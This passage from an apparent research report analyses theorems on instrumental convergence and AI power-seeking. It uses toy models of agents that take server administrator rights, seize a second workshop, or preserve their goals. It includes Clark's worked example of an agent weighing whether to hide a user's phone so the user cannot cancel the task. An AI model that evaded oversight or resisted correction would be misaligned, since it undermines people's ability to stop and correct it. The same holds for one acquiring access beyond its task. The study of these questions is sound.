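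He gives the agent a random utility function and asks how often it chooses the more powerful of two positions. A kind of power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the other, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. The result must hold for every probability distribution over utility functions that meets three conditions: relabelling outcomes doesn't change a function's probability, no range of functions has zero probability, and the agent almost surely cares about some outcomes more than others.

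Tarsney then defines four kinds of power.

| Kind of power | The more powerful position offers | Convergence | Does the proof relabel outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | all the other position's lotteries, and more | strict | no |
| Interiority | all the other position's lotteries, and every lottery close to them | absolute | no |
| Permuted inclusion | a relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, and more | weak | yes |
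| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries, and every lottery close to them | strict | yes |

For inclusion and interiority, the argument works for each goal separately. In the milk errand, the possible outcomes are milk on time, milk late and no milk, which the agent values at 1, 0.5 and 0. Position one offers a single lottery, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which is worth 0.65. Position two offers that lottery and every other whose probabilities are each within 0.05 of the original. There the agent can move 5 percentage points from "no milk" to "on time", which raises the value to 0.70. An agent that wanted you to have no milk could move the same 5 points the other way. Any agent that doesn't value all three outcomes equally therefore prefers position two. To reach it, the milk agent would accept a risk of less than 1 in 14 of getting no milk.

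The environment has to provide positions that let an agent keep all its old options and gain new ones. Tarsney admits that real choices rarely do this, because almost every choice gives something up. For example, an agent that spends 5 minutes getting a bicycle can still walk, but it can no longer walk to the shop and be back within 30 minutes of the request. Money, energy and computing power come closer to expanding an agent's options in every direction, but Tarsney calls even this an idealisation.

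One person's power, in his sense, also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

### Whether the agent cares how it gets there

Tarsney's argument from inclusion works only if both positions can lead to some of the same outcomes. Gallow would question this. He distinguishes small-world decisions, in which different acts can lead to the same outcome, from grand-world decisions, in which every outcome includes what the agent did. In a grand-world decision, milk that the agent fetched by stealing a bicycle is a different outcome from milk that it fetched on foot. No lottery is available after both choices, so neither position can include the other.

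Gallow thinks real agents face grand-world decisions, since an agent might care about its own conduct. He proves that for any act in such a decision, infinitely many sets of desires make it better than every alternative.

The right description of an assigned task depends on what the objective covers. If the objective is only about the milk, the two deliveries count as one outcome and Tarsney's comparison applies. If the system takes the request to rule out theft, it values the two deliveries differently, and the option to steal may be worth nothing to it.

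Tarsney accepts that an agent might be averse to power-seeking in itself, and that absolute convergence would then fail. But he suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so the weaker forms of convergence could still hold. This again assumes symmetry, now between liking and disliking an act. The assumption is a poor one for assigned tasks, because people are far more likely to want an assistant that avoids stealing than one that enjoys it.

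### Drawing desires at random

Gallow also asks what would follow if a superintelligence's desires were a random draw, as he thinks Bostrom's argument assumes. He gives each possible world a number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. The numbers are drawn independently, with the same expected value for every world, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it. Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts.

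Gallow finds three biases that appear when there are more acts to choose from. He measures the first by assuming that all the utilities come from the same normal distribution.

- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose two acts each lead to a known world, and a third is a coin toss between two other worlds. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is less often extreme. It is the best act about 30 per cent of the time, against about 35 per cent for each of the other two.
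- **Keeping choices open.** An agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. The first is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so the agent waits nine times out of ten.
- **Preserving its desires.** If the agent changes its desires, it will later choose *a*. If it keeps them, it can choose whichever of *a* and *b* it now prefers. It cares about whether its desires change, so there are three possible results, and two of them require keeping its desires. It keeps them two times out of three.

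*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the last bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's assumptions are a kind of symmetry, although his basic conditions don't require closure under permutation. They allow the numbers to vary widely for some worlds and hardly at all for others, so relabelling worlds can change how likely a set of desires is. But they guarantee that every set of desires is exactly as likely as its mirror image, in which each number is reflected about the average so that the best worlds become the worst. If a set of desires favours one act over another, its mirror image favours the other, so neither act in a pair is more likely to be favoured.

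Drawing every world's number from the same bell curve adds full permutation symmetry, and the nine-in-ten figure for the prizes depends on that symmetry. Under the basic conditions alone, an agent could love or hate the first prize and barely care about the others, and it would then take the first prize almost half the time.

Ordinary tasks break both symmetries. The mirror image of bringing milk as soon as possible is bringing it as late as possible, which nobody asks for. The values assigned to different worlds aren't independent either, since milk at 9.00 is worth nearly the same as milk at 9.01. In an online reply to a critic, Gallow himself said that the place to object is his way of spreading probability over desires.

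He thinks the biases give weak support to Bostrom's conclusion, even if we accept the random draw. None of them favours acquiring resources as such. Better technology or greater intelligence may leave more to chance, because the agent can't predict what it will do with them. The preference for more choices isn't a preference for survival either. In one of his examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, it has eleven plans, and ten of them begin with roulette, so if every plan is equally likely, the agent will probably play.

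The biases can also work against each other. Keeping choices open makes more plans available, but those plans may be less predictable, and Gallow said in the same exchange that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in his critic's example. A bias towards an act also doesn't make the act likely. When asked to pick a number up to a billion, people choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom choose either.

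When the task is fixed, the objective isn't drawn at random. We know the objective of the agent sent to buy milk, so its best plan depends on the shop, the traffic and the bicycle.

### Options that power does not rank

Tarsney's treatment of uncertainty about goals leads to a different limit. He proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict a random agent's choices in every case. For example, with four equally likely outcomes, one position might let the agent remove any one outcome, leaving the other three at 1/3 each. Another might let it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

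An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless should remove the bad one, which gives it a value of 1, compared with 5/6 for raising a good outcome. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless should raise the good one, for a value of 1/2 instead of 1/3. The two agents' objectives belong to different orbits, so the relabelling condition doesn't require them to be equally likely. So we can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about how its goals arise.

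When we know the task, we can calculate which position serves it better, so we don't need to rank positions by power to make a prediction.

Tarsney expects power to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. How much the agent would risk for absolute power depends on its prospects otherwise. If the milk agent already has a 99 per cent chance of bringing the milk on time, and cares about nothing else, absolute power would add only one percentage point. It should refuse any bid for absolute power that has more than a 1 per cent chance of ending with no milk. If its chance of success were only 20 per cent, it should accept a far larger risk.

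### The cost of being overruled

Clark's argument is based on human oversight, meaning that people can stop an agent or change its goal at any time. Let v be the probability that they do, and L the average loss to the goal if they do. The agent then expects to lose v × L, so if L is positive, it does better when people are less likely to intervene. Clark says the argument answers Gallow because it doesn't depend on any distribution over goals.

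The argument has three main premises. Achieving the goal must require the agent to keep running with its objective unchanged for some time. The definition of success must not include people existing and doing well. The agent must also hold the goal as "settled", meaning it doesn't expect people who overrule it to catch its mistakes or tell it anything useful about what it should be doing.

These premises select the goals in advance, which removes the need for a distribution over them. They exclude an agent that wants to be shut down, because it doesn't need to keep running, and an agent that welcomes correction, because it doesn't count as settled. The remaining goals are those for which an intervention is a loss. Clark grants that, with its conditions attached, the claim is "nearly analytic", or close to true by definition. This case resembles a task family in which no task favours A, so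 the permutation condition holds trivially. The argument can't establish how many real systems have such goals.

For an assigned task, though, Clark's premises are easier to check than a distribution over objectives. An agent must keep running to finish most errands, but if it orders milk from a delivery service, the milk will arrive even if someone then switches the agent off. Clark excludes tasks that an agent can hand over in this way. If the instruction is to fetch milk unless you call it off, cancelling doesn't set back the goal, so L is zero and the incentive disappears. The incentive remains only if the agent's goal is to have the milk delivered whatever you say later.

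Clark also says that a positive incentive doesn't determine what the agent will do, because acting on it has drawbacks. Suppose the completed errand is worth 100 to the agent, and there is a 1 per cent chance that you cancel, which would make it lose 60, so its expected loss is 0.6. Hiding your phone has a 50 per cent chance of halving this loss, which is worth 0.15 on average. But the delay reduces the agent's payoff by 1, and there is a 20 per cent chance that you notice and end the errand, in which case it loses all 100. On Clark's formula, hiding the phone leaves the agent about 20.7 worse off than accepting that you might cancel. If you were 50 per cent likely to cancel and only 2 per cent likely to notice, hiding the phone would leave it 5.1 better off.

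## Coding to tests, answering questions and meeting a quota

People ask an AI system for different programs, answers or numbers of units from day to day, but they seldom change their minds about whether it should finish with more control over their computers than it started with. A family of tasks can therefore be highly symmetric and still lack the relabellings that Theorem 3.6 needs, which must turn a task that favours A (the outcomes the agent can reach without extra power) into one that favours B (the outcomes it can reach with extra power).

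Three small models, for programs, questions and quotas, illustrate how this works out. They were made for this report, with numbers small enough to count by hand.

A family of reward functions is partly symmetric if some relabellings turn it into itself and others do not. If a relabelling only rearranges A's endings among themselves, a reward function with its best ending in A still has its best ending there after relabelling, so the relabelling supplies no partner that favours B. If a relabelling instead carries every ending in A to an ending in B and leaves some reward function unchanged, every ending in A has the same reward as some ending in B, so that reward function cannot strictly favour A.

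### Coding until the tests pass

An agent writes a program, which a firm tests. While working, the agent can acquire administrator rights to the firm's servers, which would let it copy other teams' files, rent more computing power or leave a program of its own running after the job ends. The program can pass or fail the tests in every case, so there are eight endings. Set A contains the two endings in which the agent doesn't acquire the rights, and set B contains the six in which it does.

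Suppose first that a single ending, which could be any of them, earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. Of the eight possible reward functions, two favour A and six favour B, a ratio of three to one. The theorem guarantees at least this ratio in every orbit when the family contains all reward functions, because B contains three copies of A, one for each use of the rights.

The firm's actual reward gives 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, whatever the agent did on the servers. The best ending in A is worth 1, and so are three endings in B, so the agent has no reason either to take the rights or to leave them alone.

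The agent's choice then depends on how it breaks ties, and Turner and Tadepalli cover two ways of describing this. In one, a set of options scores 1 if it contains a best option, so A and B tie at 1. In the other, the agent picks uniformly at random among its best options. One of the four best endings is in A and three are in B, so this agent takes the rights 75 per cent of the time, even though it gains nothing by doing so. If the model treated the three uses as a single ending, the figure would be 50 per cent.

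Acquiring the rights takes time and might alert someone, so suppose that it reduces the agent's reward by 0.01. Passing without the rights is still worth 1, but passing with them is now worth 0.99. The agent therefore does not acquire the rights, and its choice no longer depends on random tie-breaking.

The tests can also give the agent a reason to take administrator rights. If one of them reads a file that only an administrator can open, the agent cannot pass without the rights. Every passing ending is then in B, and the agent takes the rights unless the penalty for doing so is greater than the value of passing. In other cases, the rights only make passing more likely. If passing is worth 1 and the rights raise the chance of it from 90 to 99 per cent, they are worth 0.09 to the agent, which will take them at a penalty of 0.01 but not at a penalty of 0.1.

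### Swapping the program the firm wants

To apply the theorem, we need a family of tasks. Suppose the agent can write a payroll program or a booking program, with each program passing only its own tests. Each of the eight endings now combines one of these programs with either no rights or one of the three uses. The family has two tasks, one that rewards payroll and one that rewards booking.

Swapping payroll with booking at every level of access turns each task into the other. The firm could easily assign either, so the relabelled task is still in the family. But the relabelling only swaps A's two endings with each other, which changes what the agent delivers but not its access.

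Of the 40,320 ways to relabel eight endings, 1,152 map this family to itself, and 648 of those send both of A's endings into B. The theorem uses such relabellings to turn tasks that favour A into tasks that favour B, but here both tasks are ties. Once the rights cost 0.01, both tasks favour A. Only 72 relabellings then map the family to itself, and all of them keep A's endings in A. The permutation condition therefore fails for every n, and so does the conclusion, since two tasks favour A and none favours B.

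The table shows the payroll task and its two missing partners, which come from swapping "no rights" with "rights used to copy files". It leaves out the endings where the tests fail, which are never better than the best passing ending.

| Reward function | Pass, no rights | Pass, rights used to copy files | Pass, rights used otherwise | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 1 | 1 | 1 | neither |
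| Passing, less a small cost for the rights | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | A |
| Its partner | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | B |
| Passing, only if the agent took no rights | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Its partner | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |

A firm that forbids the agent to touch the servers might well assign the reward in the fourth row. The fifth row rewards passing only if the agent gained access and copied other teams' files. Nobody who wants payroll software would choose that reward, although it is no harder to write down than the fourth.

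Security testing is an exception, because firms pay testers to break into their systems and the reward does depend on gaining access. If the family also included jobs that reward a working program only after the agent has taken the rights and used them in a given way, the fourth row would have counterparts. With one such job for each of the three uses, the theorem would apply with n equal to 3. The agent would take the rights in most of these tasks because most of them reward doing so.

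### Whether three uses are three endings

The three-to-one ratio depends on listing three uses of the rights. If ten were listed, the ratio would be ten to one. Several people raised this worry with Turner about his earlier theorems, and he answered it in the essay *MDPs are not subjective*.

His example is the screen that ends a game of Pac-Man after a ghost catches the player. Suppose someone says that this screen is really 5 googolplex different terminal states that look alike to us. Most reward functions would then make it best to die at once, because dying would lead to far more endings than staying alive.

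Turner replied that this is a false claim about how the agent works. Whoever trains the agent decides how to encode the game as input, for example as a picture of the screen, and which actions the agent can take. The rules of the game then determine which states exist and how they connect. If there really were 5 googolplex endings, one could specify reward functions that treated them differently, which is impossible with the usual encoding.

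One reader replied that the subjectivity had only moved to the choice of encoding. A designer could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after. Surviving and dying would then each lead to one ending, so the theorem would give no advantage to survival.

Turner's test gives a partial answer for the coding agent. The servers keep logs, so a firm could specify a reward that distinguishes copying files from renting computers. These uses count as separate endings if the agent's encoding includes the logs. But the firm's actual reward is the same for both, so the number of uses affects only how an indifferent agent breaks ties.

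### Multiple-choice questions

Now suppose the agent answers questions with four options, exactly one of which earns a reward of 1. If an ending is the option the agent picks, there are four endings and four tasks, one for each possible correct answer. This family of tasks is closed under permutation, because each of the 24 ways to relabel the options turns every task into a task in the family. Examiners do this kind of relabeling when they shuffle answer options.

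The agent can pick the same four answers with or without the administrator rights, so A and B are the same set. Turner and Tadepalli point out in a footnote that, under their definition, a set contains any number of copies of itself. The theorem therefore applies for every n, but only trivially, since no task favours A.

The model could also record whether the agent took the rights, which gives eight endings, four in A and four in B. Each set then contains one copy of the other, so even if every reward function were allowed, each orbit would have exactly as many members that favour A as favour B. For the four real tasks, 384 relabellings preserve the family, and 24 of those carry all of A into B by swapping each answer with its twin. All four tasks are ties, so again there is no preference for these relabellings to reverse. If taking the rights slightly lowers the reward, all four tasks favour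 A, and the only relabellings that still preserve the family are the 24 that shuffle the answers the same way at both levels of access.

This family is fully symmetric across answers, but it produces no tendency towards power because the agent doesn't need power to give any of those answers.

### An agent that can only send messages

Most questions have no list of options, and the agent answers in its own words. In the online discussion of *MDPs are not subjective*, a reader asked Turner about a salesperson chatbot. The state might be everything the chatbot and the customer have written so far, including messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser. The reader pointed out that if each state's reward is an independent random draw, every state would then have the same power.

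Turner agreed and saw no problem. A small example shows why there is no tendency. Suppose an agent sends three messages, each "yes" or "no", and the eight possible transcripts are the endings. Four begin with "yes" and four with "no". Swapping "yes" and "no" in the first message turns every reward function that makes "yes" the best first message into one that makes "no" the best, and vice versa, so neither can be best for most reward functions in any orbit.

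The reader was thinking of a far more capable chatbot, which might send a message that took over the customer's computer and then most computers on the internet, and finally created whatever records counted as payments. If such a message existed and the reward was the customer's payments, an optimal chatbot would send it or another message at least as profitable.

Turner replied that this was one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. He added that the agent would send any message if it earned the most reward, so the observation was trivial. In the model, nothing in the world can expand or restrict the agent's ability to output text, so the agent has no power to gain or lose and only chooses between transcripts.

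Turner and the reader were describing different models, and the reader later took the blame for the confusion. The reader's states recorded the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, with a reward that depended on money, while Turner's states were text. The distinction also matters for question answering. If the reward depends only on the words of the answer, as in the multiple-choice model, power is useless to the agent. If the reward depends on what the answer causes, such as a purchase or a customer's return visit, control over the customer could be useful, but counting relabelled transcripts doesn't show whether it is.

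The reader also objected that adding a log of the agent's past actions to any environment makes every state as powerful as every other, yet a log that affects nothing shouldn't make an agent less dangerous. Turner replied that there is no tendency to seek power across all rewards on the logged environment, but rewards that ignore the log behave as they did without it. This matches his conclusion about objectives over actions and observations.

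A chat transcript is a log of this kind. The family of all rewards over transcripts is fully symmetric and shows no tendency toward power-seeking, but the narrower family of rewards that depend on only a small part of the transcript may show one.

### When the agent has to find the answer

A question-answering system might want more resources mainly because it doesn't know the answer, and the multiple-choice model omits this reason. In Turner and Tadepalli's set-up, the reward function is an input to the decision procedure. An agent whose reward function gives 1 to the third option already knows that the third option is correct, so it has nothing to look up.

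We can represent the agent's ignorance by treating each answer as a lottery between two outcomes, "right" and "wrong", with values of 1 and 0. Suppose the agent is asked which of four companies had the highest revenue last year, and gives them probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Its best guess has an expected value of 0.4. If a subscription database would let it answer correctly 95 per cent of the time, access to the database adds 0.55. More computing power raises the expected value in the same way when a question needs a long calculation.

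Access to the database would help even an agent with the opposite goal, one that earned 1 for a wrong answer. Without the database, it could name the least likely company and be wrong 90 per cent of the time. With the database, it could name a company that the database ruled out and be wrong about 98 per cent of the time, if the database's errors are spread evenly over the other three companies. Both reward functions favour B, so there is no A-favouring task for a relabelling to turn into a B-favouring one. Free information cannot make an agent that maximises expected reward worse off, because the agent can always ignore it.

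The size of the incentive depends on the question. If the agent is 99.9 per cent sure of the capital of France, the database is worth at most 0.001. With a penalty of 0.1 for access, the agent would have an incentive to access the database for the question about revenue but not for the one about France.

### Meeting a quota

The third agent can make 0, 1 or 2 units in its workshop. It could also take over a second workshop and then make from 0 to 9 units. There are 13 endings, three in A and ten in B. The firm orders at least q units, where q is between 1 and 9, and the reward is 1 if the agent meets the order and 0 otherwise.

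If every reward function over the 13 endings were allowed, the theorem would guarantee B a three-to-one majority, because B contains three copies of A with one ending left over. Most of the firm's nine tasks also favour B, because the agent needs the second workshop for the seven orders from 3 to 9. It is indifferent for orders of 1 and 2, which it can fill either way.

The theorem doesn't explain this, because no task favours A. None of the nine tasks is a relabelled version of another. An order for at least 1 unit has 11 successful endings, an order for at least 2 has 9, and the orders for at least 3 to at least 9 units have 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Relabelling never changes the number of successful endings, so each order is in its own orbit. Together the nine orbits contain 6,604 reward functions, and the firm would assign nine of them.

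Eight of the roughly 6.2 billion relabellings of the 13 endings preserve this family. They can only swap endings with the same number of units, such as "2 units without the second workshop" and "2 units with it". One of the eight makes all three possible swaps, which maps every ending in A to one in B. Since it leaves every order's reward unchanged, no order can strictly favour A. This shows that a free second workshop never hurts the agent, but we need the production figures to learn that it helps with seven of the nine orders.

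Now suppose that taking over the second workshop costs 0.05. The orders for 1 and 2 units then favour A, and the other seven still favour B. The only relabelling that preserves the family is now the one that changes nothing, so the permutation condition fails. Although most of the orders still favour the takeover, the tendency in the theorem's sense also fails, because each of the two small orders is alone in its orbit and favours A.

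Uncertainty changes the result for small orders again. Suppose each unit has a 10 per cent chance of being defective and only sound units count towards the order. With two units, the agent meets an order for 2 with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With nine units, it is almost certain to have at least 2 sound ones, so the second workshop adds about 0.19 to the probability of success, which is more than its cost. For an order of 1 unit, the agent already succeeds 99 per cent of the time, so the second workshop would add only about 0.01 and the agent leaves it alone.

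### Orders for an exact number

If the firm wants exactly q units, perhaps because it has nowhere to store a surplus, the family of tasks behaves differently. Each task now rewards only one number of units, and we can describe an ending by just the number of units made. Making 0 to 2 units needs no extra power, so these three endings form A, and the seven from 3 to 9 form B.

The tasks "exactly 1" and "exactly 2" favour A. Swapping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 turns them into "exactly 3" and "exactly 4". Two other relabellings turn the original pair into "exactly 5" and "exactly 6", and into "exactly 7" and "exactly 8". These six tasks are distinct, favour B and are orders the firm might place. The family of possible orders isn't closed under permutation, because nobody orders exactly 0 units, but it meets the looser condition with n equal to 3. Theorem 3.6 therefore guarantees a majority of at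 least three to one for B, and the true ratio is seven to two.

The theorem works here because the firm varies the number of units, which determines whether the agent needs the second workshop. It would also work for the coding family if the firm asked for many different programs and the agent could write only a few of them without administrator rights. But the theorem is a roundabout way to reach the result. To use it, we have to know which orders exceed the agent's own capacity, and once we know that, we can count them without the theorem.

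### Satisficers

A quota is part of an objective because it determines which endings earn reward. Satisficing, which Turner and Tadepalli trace to the economist Herbert Simon, is a way of choosing that an agent can apply to any objective. The satisficer in their paper picks at random among the options that reach its threshold, as in the Pac-Man example. If no option reaches it, the model assigns every option probability zero and so makes no prediction.

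The guarantee of n to one, for a B that contains n copies of A, covers satisficers at any threshold, so an agent that is content with any good-enough result can't be assumed to be less inclined to seek power than a maximiser. The guarantee requires only that the agent choose by expected utility, not that it want more of anything.

In the workshop example, the utility is the number of units made and the threshold is the size of the order. If the agent must make at least 1 unit, 2 endings in A and 9 in B are good enough, so it takes over the second workshop with a probability of 9/11, or about 82 per cent. If it must make at least 2, 1 ending in A and 8 in B are good enough, and the probability rises to 8/9, or about 89 per cent. For orders of 3 or more units, it is 100 per cent.

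A maximiser that has the quota as its objective and breaks ties at random picks from the same endings as the satisficer, with the same chances. The two agents behave differently when power carries a penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 for the second workshop, the maximiser stays in its own workshop for orders of 1 and 2 units. If the satisficer's utility is the number of units minus the same penalty, making 1 unit with the second workshop is worth 0.95, just below a threshold of 1. Eight endings in B and two in A still qualify, so the satisficer takes the second workshop 80 per cent of the time. For an order of 2 units, it does so 87.5 per cent of the time.

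These results depend on the threshold. If the satisficer's utility is the quota reward minus the cost, meeting an order of 1 unit is worth 1 in A and 0.95 in B. At a threshold of 1, only A's endings qualify, and the agent never takes the second workshop. At a threshold of 0.9, its chance of taking it goes back to 9/11.

When the threshold is low, the agent is more likely to choose B, whichever endings are the good ones. At a threshold of 1 unit, 11 of the 13 endings qualify. A can hold at most three of those 11 however we relabel the endings, so B is always the likelier choice. At a threshold of 9 units, only one ending qualifies, and relabelling can place it in A in 3 cases out of 13. The lower the threshold, the more closely the agent's choice follows the number of endings in each list.

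The assumption that all acceptable endings are equally likely therefore matters more for a satisficer than for a maximiser. If the agent could use the second workshop in three distinguishable ways, its chance of taking it for an order of 1 unit would rise from 9/11 to 27/29, or about 93 per cent. Turner's point about encodings limits how freely a modeller can lengthen the list of endings, but the endings on a fixed list need not be equally likely. An agent that starts with the equipment in front of it would usually stop there. If each ending in A were 20 times as likely as each ending in B, the agent would stay in its own workshop about 82 per cent of the time.

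Turner and Tadepalli have a related result for quantilizers, which are agents that draw at random from, for example, the best tenth of their options. Their proof assumes that every option starts out equally likely. They conjecture that the result also holds for other starting probabilities, as long as no option in B is less likely than any option in A. An agent that draws its plans from what ordinary workers do would not meet this condition, because few workers respond to an order for one unit by taking over another workshop.

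### The cases side by side

In the table, "trivially" means that no task in the family favours A, so the permutation condition holds without supporting any prediction.

| Task family | Closed under permutation? | What Theorem 3.6 implies | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, extra access is free | No | Nothing; the condition holds trivially | How the agent breaks ties |
| Coding, extra access has a small cost | No | Nothing; the condition fails | The cost, which favours A |
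| Coding, tests cannot pass without access | No | Nothing; the condition holds trivially | The tests, which favour B |
| Four-option questions, agent knows the answer | Yes, over the four answers | Nothing; the condition holds trivially | Any cost of access, which favours A |
| Questions the agent has to research | No | Nothing; the condition holds trivially if access is free | How much access improves its chance of being right, compared with the cost |
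| Orders for at least 1 to 9 units, power is free | No | Nothing; the condition holds trivially | Whether the order exceeds 2 units |
| The same orders, power has a small cost | No | Nothing; the condition fails | Whether the order exceeds 2 units, and how reliable production is |
| Orders for exactly 1 to 9 units | No, but the looser condition holds | At least three times as many orders favour B as favour A | Whether the order exceeds 2 units |
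| Satisficer, every utility function over the 13 workshop endings | Yes | At least three times as many utility functions favour B as favour A | For a given task, the threshold and how likely each ending is to come up |

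## Whether counting objectives shows how likely they are

Theorem 3.6 is more informative about orders for an exact number of units than about the firm's other tasks. Seven of the nine possible orders favour taking over the second workshop. But if nine in ten of the orders the firm places are for 1 or 2 units, the agent will usually stay in its own workshop. The theorem is about how many of the possible orders favour taking over, so to predict what the agent will do, we also need to know how often the firm places each one.

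Turner and Tadepalli guarantee that each objective favouring A has n partners that favour B. If every partner is at least c times as likely as the objective it is paired with, the odds in favour of B are at least n × c to one. With three partners each, the odds are at least even if every partner is at least a third as likely as its original. Suppose the firm orders exactly 1 unit forty times a year, exactly 2 units forty times, and every larger number once. Then c is 1/40, the guaranteed odds in favour of B are 3 to 40, and the actual odds are 7 to 80.

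Turner explained his results with Minesweeper, a game in which the player uncovers tiles on a grid while avoiding hidden mines. His earliest results were like learning that at least half the tiles hide mines. A player who knows that all the mines are on the right can still safely click on the left. The orbit results are like learning that for every tile, either it or its mirror image across the board's diagonal hides a mine. The mines then can't all be on the right, because some tiles on the left have mirror images that are also on the left.

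Most objectives could lead to power-seeking even if designers rarely choose those objectives. On an 8-by-8 Minesweeper board with mines on the diagonal and everywhere above it, 36 of the 64 tiles have mines, but a player who only clicks below the diagonal never hits one. Turner conceded that AI designers may resemble this player.

### A count that became a probability

Turner's most extreme count comes from an agent that watches a black-and-white webcam picture, 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and chooses one pixel to flip at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it dies, and its later choices don't affect the picture. If it flips the second pixel instead, it can still produce 10,000^49, or 10^196, different sequences of pictures. If an objective can assign any number to any sequence, then, leaving ties aside, the objectives that favor survival outnumber those that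 favor death by at least 10^196 to one in every orbit. If flipping the first pixel left the agent able to flip only two of the pixels from then on, instead of killing it, the ratio would still be more than 10^181 to one.

To convey the size of the first number, Turner asked readers to pick one atom in the universe and then draw another at random. He said it was about 10^117 times more likely that the two were the same atom than that an objective would favour dying. A reader asked whether this claim about probability assumed that all objectives were equally likely. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, replied that the theorems only establish how many objectives of one kind exist for each objective of the other kind. He agreed that the comparison with atoms made sense only if all objectives were equally likely. Turner said he had used equal probabilities to show how strong the tendency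 was, and that his main result was the count.

Equal weights are the right assumption for some agents. Chess programs traditionally look several moves ahead and score the positions they find. In one experiment, the scores were random numbers, and programs that looked further ahead still beat those that looked less far. A move that leaves many positions within reach has more chances of leading to the highest random score, and having many moves available is also an advantage in chess. Every relabelling was equally likely because the scores were random. A firm doesn't choose its orders at random, and training may not produce goals at random either.

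### What happens if simple objectives are likelier

The same reader asked what would happen under a simplicity prior, which halves an objective's weight for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that calculates it. An objective that needs 30 more bits than another is therefore about a billion times less likely. Program length is only one measure of simplicity, and nobody has shown that training follows it, but it is a natural choice for someone who expects training to favour simple solutions.

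Shah first answered that the numbers would change but the conclusion would probably be similar. For every objective that didn't favour power, he expected to find N relabelled versions that did, each needing at most a small constant number of extra bits. If that constant were 10 bits, each version would have at least about a thousandth of the original's weight, and a million versions together would have at least about a thousand times its weight.

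Another reader pointed out that N relabellings need N different names. Specifying one of 1,024 relabellings takes 10 bits, so each relabelled objective may have only 1/1,024 of the original's weight. Together, the 1,024 versions are then guaranteed only as much weight as the original, even if nothing else adds bits. Shah accepted this and revised his claim to include the bits needed for the name. He thought that power-seeking would be "at best a little less probable" on this argument, though he didn't expect the bound to be close to the true figure.

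The reader then objected to the remaining constant. A program that searches for a suitable relabelling has to check whether each candidate turns objectives that favour A into objectives that favour B. The program must therefore contain a description of the environment, which takes more bits the more complex the environment is. The reader thought that describing even a very simple environment would take well over 100 bits.

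Suppose, generously, that it needs 20. Then each of the 1,024 relabelled objectives is at most 30 bits longer than the original, so its weight is at least 2^−30 of the original's. All of them together are guaranteed

1,024 × 2^−30 = 2^10 × 2^−30 = 2^−20

of the original's weight, or about one millionth. The number of relabellings has cancelled out, because each doubling of N adds one bit to every name. With 10^196 relabellings the guarantee would still be one millionth, and so it would be with one. If the description of the environment took 100 bits, the guarantee would fall to about one part in 10^30.

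Shah retracted his original claim. He still thought similar results would probably hold in practice, but said the case for this was weaker than he had believed and the effect was probably weaker too.

The figure of 2^−20 is only a lower bound. It assumes that the shortest description of a relabelled objective is the original's description followed by the relabelling, but there is often a shorter one. In Pac-Man, "10 for the cherry and 5 for the ghost" is as short as "10 for the ghost and 5 for the cherry", so the two objectives should have about the same weight. The reader who raised the objection also said that the true probability could be higher, but that Shah's argument didn't show it.

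Turner had proved a version of the bound himself in an earlier essay. He showed that power-seeking objectives together have at least 2^−C times the weight of the objectives that choose a fixed alternative, where C is the number of extra bits that a single relabelling adds to an objective's description. He first treated C as the same for every environment, but the essay now says that the bound gets weaker as the environment gets more complex, for the reason the reader gave. He expected the bound to be too low by several orders of magnitude, because some power-seeking objectives have short descriptions of their own and the many relabellings that would work are unlikely to all be complicated.

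In the exchange with Shah, Turner referred back to these arguments and added a new one. An objective that gives 1 for taking a certain action at a certain step, after a certain history, and 0 otherwise, is short to write down whichever action it names. Every course of action therefore has simple objectives that favour it, so a preference for simplicity should do little to favour one course over another. But this reply concerns objectives that can reward the agent's own actions, and Turner already held that these produce no tendency towards power. The reply is a good reason to think that a simplicity prior wouldn't create a tendency there, but it doesn't show that the majority of 10^196 to one still holds under such a prior for objectives that depend only on the pictures.

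For simple objectives, the odds can't be as high as the 10^196 to one that the count gives, because the weights of all objectives add up to at most 1. If an objective that favours death has a weight of 1/1,000, objectives that outweighed it by 10^196 to one would need a total weight of 10^193. The odds can therefore match the count only against objectives with a weight below 10^−196, which take more than about 650 bits to describe. That is roughly 80 characters of computer code, and many languages could express "1 if the agent dies at the first step" in fewer.

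The choice of programming language also matters. Turner noted that some languages might give particularly short programs to objectives that don't lead to power-seeking. Switching languages changes every program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, but if that number is 20, the switch can change the odds by a factor of about a million. He also noted that if a prior made power-seeking very unlikely, relabelling the prior would make power-seeking very likely. That is true, but the relabelled prior would treat an objective as simple if its swapped version had a short description, and there is no evident reason why training would favour objectives on that basis.

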